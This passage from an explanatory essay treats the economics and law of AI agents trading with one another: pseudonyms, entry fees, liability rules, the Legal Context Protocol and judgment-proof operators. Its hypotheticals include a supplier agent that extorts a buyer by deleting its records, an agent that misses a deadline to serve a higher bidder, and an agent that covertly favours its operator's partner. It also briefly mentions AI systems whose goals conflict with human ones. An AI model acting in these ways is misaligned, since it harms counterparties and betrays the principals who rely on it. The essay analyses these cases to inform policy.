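*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) modelled this problem for early internet communities. In each round, players play a prisoner's dilemma with randomly assigned partners. Everyone can see the history of every name, but a player can take a new name at no cost. Some players also leave each round while others join. If names were permanent, players could sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who had just cheated, but when players can change names, a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer.

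One answer is for everybody to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. This works in theory, but a single typing error or malicious player then ends cooperation for the whole community. In a sturdier convention, newcomers cooperate with established players, who are allowed to take advantage of them for a while. A player who starts over under a new name has to go through this period again.

Distrust of newcomers also hurts honest ones, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does appreciably better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. Over a whole stay, each player loses about half the gain from one cooperative deal. That is about 5% of the possible total if players stay for ten rounds on average, and 11% if they stay for five. Distrust therefore takes away a larger share of the possible gains in a market of short-lived agents.

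### What a new name should cost

A marketplace could charge for each new name instead. Suppose buyers pay for the database job in advance, and everyone hears of a breach before the next job.

An established supplier gains 60 by defaulting, so if it is sure of finding more work under a new name, a fee slightly above 60 makes defaulting unprofitable. A fraudster that can't clean databases at all gives up no honest income by defaulting and keeps the whole 80, so the fee has to be at least 80 to keep it out.

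An honest supplier earns 20 per job, so it needs four jobs to recover a fee of 80. A supplier that expects four jobs on average has a 75% chance of getting another after each one, and 75% is also the chance at which repeated dealing makes honesty pay. The fee therefore mainly shuts out suppliers that would have been tempted to cheat anyway, but it also shuts out any honest agent that exists for a single task.

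If only half of all breaches are recorded, a fraudster can cheat twice on average before buyers find out. The fee must then be 160, which an honest supplier needs eight jobs to recover. Larger jobs cause a similar problem, as they do with deposits. A fee high enough to protect an advance of 8,000 would take 400 ordinary jobs to earn back. Friedman and Resnick find the same difficulty when some players are much richer than others, because a fee high enough to deter the richer players also excludes the poorer ones.

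Instead of charging the fee, the marketplace could impose dues by giving new suppliers worse terms at first. It could pay them only on completion, so they would have no advance to steal. That alone wouldn't deter an established supplier from taking one advance and starting again as a newcomer, because it would still earn 20 on each later job. If newcomers also had to accept a price of 65 for their first four jobs, starting again would cost the supplier 60 and cancel the gain from cheating. The marketplace could also require deposits, which honest suppliers would get back, but someone would have to judge each breach.

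### Keeping watch without exposing everyone

The marketplace could avoid both fees and dues by making everyone trade under their legal name, but Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use a leaked log of agents' activity to choose which agents to rob and which websites to plant malicious instructions on.

However, a reliable name doesn't have to be a real one. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that accountability usually fails because people can throw identities away, not because they are anonymous. Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym for each marketplace:

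1. The trader chooses a new name and seals it in the digital equivalent of an envelope lined with carbon paper.
2. An intermediary checks the trader's real identity and confirms that it has never had a name for this marketplace.
3. The intermediary signs the outside of the envelope, and the signature goes through to the name inside.
4. The trader opens the envelope and uses the signed name, which the intermediary has never seen.

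If the trader used the name at once, the intermediary could still guess whose it is, so the trader should wait. For AI agents, the scheme would have to give one name to each principal, because a principal can create as many agents as it likes. A company could still get more names by registering subsidiaries, though each one costs money.

If all online trade were one marketplace and each trader had one name, a cheat could rob only one victim, but anyone who linked a name to its owner could see everything the owner had bought. Using a separate name in each of several smaller marketplaces protects privacy but lets a cheat rob a new victim in each.

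A record can also be divided so that each party sees only the parts it needs. Under AP2, the seller receives the mandate that says what the agent may buy, while the budget goes to the payment companies. This keeps the seller from learning that the buyer would have paid 100. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a seller that processes its own payments might see the budget too.

### A reputation for carrying out threats

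Permanent names would also help an agent that wants others to fear it. Suppose a buyer refuses the supplier's demand for an extra 30, and the supplier deletes the buyer's records as threatened. The deletion costs the supplier 10, but if later targets can read about it, the supplier profits overall when the deletion adds more than a one-in-three chance that one of them will pay 30. The supplier no longer needs a program that nobody can stop, because its record of carrying out threats makes new ones believable.

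Singh's operations suggest a partial way to filter out threats. The creditor of a commitment is normally the party that benefits, and it can release the debtor. If the supplier registered "I will delete your records unless you pay" with the buyer as creditor, the buyer could release it from the commitment. A marketplace that recorded only commitments the creditor had accepted, and let the creditor end them, would therefore not recognize this kind of threat as binding. The supplier could name an accomplice as creditor instead, so the operator would also have to check whom each promised action affects. The supplier could still publish its own list of deleted databases to show that it carries out its threats.

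## Who is liable when an agent breaks a commitment

An AI agent is generally not a legal person, so a contract it makes binds either someone else or nobody. A buyer that has paid 80 for a database it never received can't sue the supplier's agent. Even if it has a record of whose agent it was, the buyer has to show that the agent's promise bound that person or company, which may be unable to pay.

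### Contracts that no human read

In the United States, the basic rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", a term that includes both simple ordering scripts and language models. Minnesota's version, *325L.14 Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), allows two such agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

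Section 14 therefore rules out the argument that there was no contract because no human saw it. Ordinary contract law still determines the effect of the terms, and Section 14 has no special rule for an agent that makes a deal its user never wanted.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL, went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide, which describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Article 7 links what a system does to a person as follows:

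1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, that procedure applies. They might agree to it in a contract or by accepting a platform's rules.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A court would look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.
3. A surprising result does not by itself break the link. The person need not have known about the particular action.

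This step, called attribution, identifies the person behind an action but not what that person owes. A user who is bound may still have a claim against the company that supplied the system, but the Model Law leaves that claim to other rules.

Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, makes an exception for actions the user could not reasonably have expected. The other side can't rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the supplier's agent offers the database job for 0.80 instead of 80. The buyer can see that something has gone wrong, so it can't hold the supplier to that price, though it probably could if the offer were 70. The majority in *Quoine* tied the question to what the programmer had in mind, but the wording of Article 8 does not.

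### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known case on whether a company can blame its software is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a small sum. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

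Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. The customer, Moffatt, received CA$650.88 in damages, or CA$812.02 with interest and fees.

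The case is weaker authority for AI contracts than its fame suggests. The tribunal decided a small claim for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on). It did not decide whether the chatbot had made a binding promise. The chatbot also only answered questions, and a human bought the tickets.

### A default after a vague instruction

Suppose the supplier's owner tells its agent only to "find work and keep the machines busy". The agent promises the buyer a clean database by Friday and collects the 80. It then gives the machine time to a customer who pays more, and misses the deadline. The buyer claims 100, the value of the database it was promised. The owner replies that nobody told the agent to make this deal or to break it.

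**The agent is a tool.** On this view, the owner made the promise by using the software and owes the 100. Its leading advocate is Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the law on people who act for others. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews her forthcoming article, which calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent must also have assets of its own to pay for losses it causes. Software meets none of these conditions, however independently it runs.

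The best reason for this view is that the buyer can't see the owner's instructions or tell whether the software followed them, and only the owner can rewrite a vague instruction. Treating software as a true legal agent would also have odd side effects. The law usually assumes that a principal knows the important facts its agent knows, so the owner might be treated as knowing everything its software had ever processed.

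DeMott would still borrow one idea from agency law. If a company gives someone the title of vice-president and lets them send purchase orders, those orders can bind the company even if it had privately forbidden them, because outsiders reasonably believed the person had authority. A company that presents an AI agent to the public could be bound in the same way. Mik doubts this is necessary. Someone dealing with Amazon's shopping bot may see only Amazon, not a company and its representative, and if the bot is a tool, the company is liable anyway.

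The tool view is less satisfying for an owner whose agent was badly made. The owner must compensate the buyer first and then try to recover the money from the developer, whose terms of service probably disclaim responsibility for faults.

**Agency law should guide duties and design.** Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, agree that software is not a legal agent, but they use agency law because it has dealt with incomplete instructions for centuries. A human agent has implied authority to do whatever they reasonably understand the task to require. Riedl and Desai give an example in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). At 3 p.m., an employer hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The choice was probably authorised, because the employer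 stressed the urgency and set no price limit.

By this test, a database job at 80 falls well within "find work". A principal who gives an agent broad discretion must accept its reasonable decisions, even ones the principal later regrets. Once the promise binds the owner, missing the deadline is the owner's breach, whether or not the owner authorised the delay.

The test gives a worse result if the agent makes an outlandish commitment, such as agreeing to buy the buyer's whole company. A human agent who exceeds their authority must usually compensate the other side personally, but software can't. If the owner had done nothing to make the agent look authorised, strict agency law would therefore leave the buyer with nobody to claim from.

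Riedl and Desai therefore apply these principles mainly to how developers train agents. They would add two duties to the usual aims of making a model helpful, honest and harmless:

- **Loyalty.** An agent told to find an item for under $500 might choose one at $450 over an identical one at $425, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the first seller. The user got what they asked for and may never learn that they overpaid. A human agent who did this would have broken the law.
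- **Disclosure.** An agent should reveal whom it acts for, so that the other side can judge whether that person is able to perform. A human agent who hides this becomes personally responsible for the contract, which gives them a reason to be open. Software has no such reason unless someone builds it in.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also uses agency law to identify problems such as hidden information, wide discretion and divided loyalty. But Kolt warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* is more optimistic about commerce, because existing payment systems already limit what an agent can do. If an agent tries to buy a rare book that two pricing programs have bid up to $24 million, the user's card company will decline the payment. These checks mostly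 protect the payer, however, so a card limit would not have stopped the supplier's agent from promising work it then failed to do.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should hold contract rights and duties themselves. They are concerned with future systems that pursue their own goals, which may conflict with ours. If humans and such systems can't make enforceable promises to each other, each side may do best to attack first. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let the two sides trade, and an AI system that profits from trade has something to lose by fighting. The lack of enforceable promises also stopped the buyer and supplier from trading at the start, but here the AI is itself a party to the contract.

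In the database case, the supplier's agent would itself owe the 100. If it had kept the profit of 20 from each of five earlier jobs, it could pay. If this was its first job, the buyer would get back the 80 at most, and only if the agent had not spent it. The owner, who gave the vague instruction and could have given a better one, might owe nothing. This arrangement suits an AI system that owns its earnings and cares about keeping them. For today's agents, which their operators can copy or delete, it would give owners an easy way to avoid liability.

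Letting owners disown their agents' deals creates a moral hazard, meaning that owners take more risk because someone else bears part of the cost. Suppose an agent agrees to clean a database for 80 before anyone knows whether the work will cost 40 or 130, which are equally likely. An owner bound by the deal gains 40 or loses 50, for an average loss of 5, so it will tell its agent to check the database first. An owner that can disown the bad deals gains 20 on average, so it does best to keep its instructions vague.

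### Laws and rulings in 2026

Lawmakers and courts have mostly moved towards holding people responsible. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes California's AB 316. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm. The supplier's owner could not use that defence in California, but the buyer would still have to prove the rest of its case.

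Developers and vendors may be liable too. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that the tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on a product-liability theory. Companies can agree among themselves who bears such losses, but Frankfurt Kurnit points out that these agreements do not bind consumers or regulators.

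Another dispute is over whether an agent needs a website's permission to act there for a user. The AI company Perplexity offered a shopping agent that logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked the agent because users' consent was not enough without Amazon's. The case had gone to an appeals court by June. If the ruling stands, an agent could make a promise with its principal's full authority and then be unable to keep it because a website blocks it.

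None of these cases involved two AI agents contracting with each other, and Frankfurt Kurnit expects cases that do to be harder. Businesses can settle some of these questions in advance in their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard clauses for this with UNCITRAL in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (2026). The May 2026 version was still a working draft that the European Law Institute had not adopted.

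### Proving the terms of a deal

To decide who broke a contract, people need to know what it said. If a supplier's website promised delivery "by Friday" when the agents made their deal but "within ten days" when the buyer complained, the buyer may have no proof of the earlier version.

On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute hearings, and a company called Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to address this. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as a free, open standard, with Google and IBM among its founding contributors. It does not dictate terms. It gives agents a standard way to find them, attach them to a payment and check them later:

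1. The supplier puts a small file at a fixed address on its website, with a link to its terms.
2. The buyer's agent downloads the terms and computes their fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It compares this with the fingerprint in the supplier's offer.
3. If the two match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays. The fingerprint goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
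4. In a dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its own copy and show that it matches.

The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only the link to the terms. Everything else is optional and falls into levels. The protocol's *Appendix E* assesses the legal effect of these levels.

| Level | What it adds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A link to the terms | Whether the terms have changed since, and whether the agent's acceptance binds its principal |
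| **2** | A fingerprint of the terms | Whether the buyer agreed to them |
| **3** | A signed acceptance | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
| **4** | A chosen law and method of settling disputes | Whether local law, especially consumer law, overrides the terms |

According to *Appendix E*, no binding court decision settles whether an agent that uses a level 1 service commits its principal. A signature at level 3 makes it harder for the buyer to deny consent, but a court might still have to decide whether the agent could give it.

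The Legal Context Protocol leaves disputes to outside bodies. At *Level 4*, the file can specify dispute rules, the governing law, a contact and the exact clause the parties accepted. It can also connect to an escrow service. Integra's version of the software offers dispute resolution backed by the American Arbitration Association, so the Association stands to gain business from a standard it helps to run. Parties can choose a different body, and the founders intend to hand control of the standard to a neutral foundation.

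For small, frequent deals, *Level 4* suggests checking the work around the time of payment, because a later dispute would cost too much. The database job probably belongs in this group. A hearing is better suited to disputes over expensive equipment. The Legal Context Protocol site gives the example of a clinic that orders an MRI scanner for $185,000 and receives a less powerful model worth $95,000. The seller's system lists only "MRI Scanner", so without a shared record of the terms, neither side can prove what they agreed to.

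The scanner dispute is invented. The association reported no real transactions or disputes under the protocol in its launch statement, and the specification on the Legal Context Protocol site was labelled a draft. The association also says the protocol makes an agreement provable, not enforceable.

### When the loser can't pay

If the buyer proves its case and wins an award of 100 against a company that has only 20, the buyer gets only 20. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay what a court awards against it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such parties take too little care, because they don't expect to pay for all the harm they might cause.

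AI agents make this problem easy to create, because someone can set up a company with almost no money, rent a capable model and have it make promises all day. Such an operator can gain by letting its agent overpromise.

Suppose the supplier's agent can accept the ordinary job, which it always completes, for a gain of 20. Or it can promise the database overnight for 110. The overnight job costs 60, leaving a gain of 50 before any liability, but it fails one time in five. A failure sends a thousand orders to the wrong addresses, which leaves the buyer 500 worse off than success would have, and the contract makes the supplier liable for the full 500.

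An operator that can pay the whole claim gains 50 from the job but expects to pay out 100, so it loses 50 on average and refuses such jobs. An operator that starts with 20 has 70 after the job. It keeps the 70 four times out of five, and the buyer takes all of it otherwise. That leaves it with 56 on average, a gain of 36, so it earns more from the overnight promise than from the ordinary job.

More generally, an operator that starts with an amount A, too little to cover the whole claim, gains on average

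0.8 × (A + 50) − A = 40 − 0.2A.

This is more than the 20 from the ordinary job whenever A is below 100.

| Operator's own money | Operator's average gain from the overnight promise | Buyer's average unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 90 |
| 20 | 36 | 86 |
| 100 | 20 | 70 |
| 300 | −20 | 30 |
| 450 or more | −50 | 0 |

If an overnight database is worth 130 to the buyer, each of these promises destroys 30 in value on average, while the ordinary job would have created 40. A rich operator can cause the same waste by running its agents through a subsidiary that holds only 20, unless a court makes the parent company pay. A buyer that knew how little the subsidiary held would refuse the deal, but an AI agent's counterparty often can't find that out.

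### Capital, insurance and developer liability

A **minimum capital** rule requires an operator to hold a certain amount of money before its agent may make promises. In this example, holding anything above 100 makes the ordinary job more attractive, even though a failure costs 500. The rule removes the incentive to overpromise, but it does not fully compensate a buyer for a failure, since an operator with 100 could pay only 150 of the 500.

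The capital requirement also has to grow with the number of promises. If one flaw in a model would make ten overnight jobs fail together, the operator must hold more than 1,000 in capital to be deterred. Like large deposits, capital rules also shut out small honest suppliers.

Insurance could pay the full 500 even when the operator could not. Operators with little money have little reason to buy it voluntarily, because it mostly protects other people's money. At a fair price, cover for an overnight promise costs 100, which would turn the poor operator's gain of 36 into a loss. So the law, a marketplace or the buyer would have to require it.

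Insurance affects the operator's care differently depending on whether the insurer can tell which promises the agent makes. If it can, it can charge 100 for each overnight promise and almost nothing for ordinary ones, and the operator chooses the ordinary work. If it can't, it must charge the same for both, and the operator gains 30 more from an overnight promise than from an ordinary one because the insurer pays for every failure. Even a rich operator would then overpromise. The insurer would have to charge everyone 100, and honest suppliers, who earn 20 a job, would leave.

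An insurer can limit this by making the operator pay the first part of each claim. If that part exceeds 150, the overnight promise is no longer worthwhile. But an operator can pay 150 after the job only if it started with 100, so the insurer has to require the same capital. The insurer may do better by reading the agent's logs, testing the agent on sample contracts or refusing to cover overnight promises.

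**Developer liability** makes the company that built the agent pay what the operator can't. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument for strict liability, which applies even without proof of carelessness. Lior accepts that an agent may have several principals, including its developer and the company that deploys it, and that they may be jointly liable.

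If the operator starts with 20 and an overnight job fails, the operator pays 70 and the developer pays the other 430. Averaged over all overnight promises, this costs the developer 86 per promise, so it would be willing to spend 5 per promise on a check that stopped the agent from accepting jobs it might not finish. The main advantage of developer liability over insurance is that a developer can change how the agent behaves, while an insurer can only price the risk or refuse to cover it.

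But a developer that sells a general-purpose model may not know whether an operator uses it to clean databases or to run a hospital's schedule. If the developer charges every operator enough to cover the riskiest use, careful operators pay for careless ones. A developer that publishes its model's weights has even less control, because anyone can download them, remove the check and use the model to promise overnight delivery.
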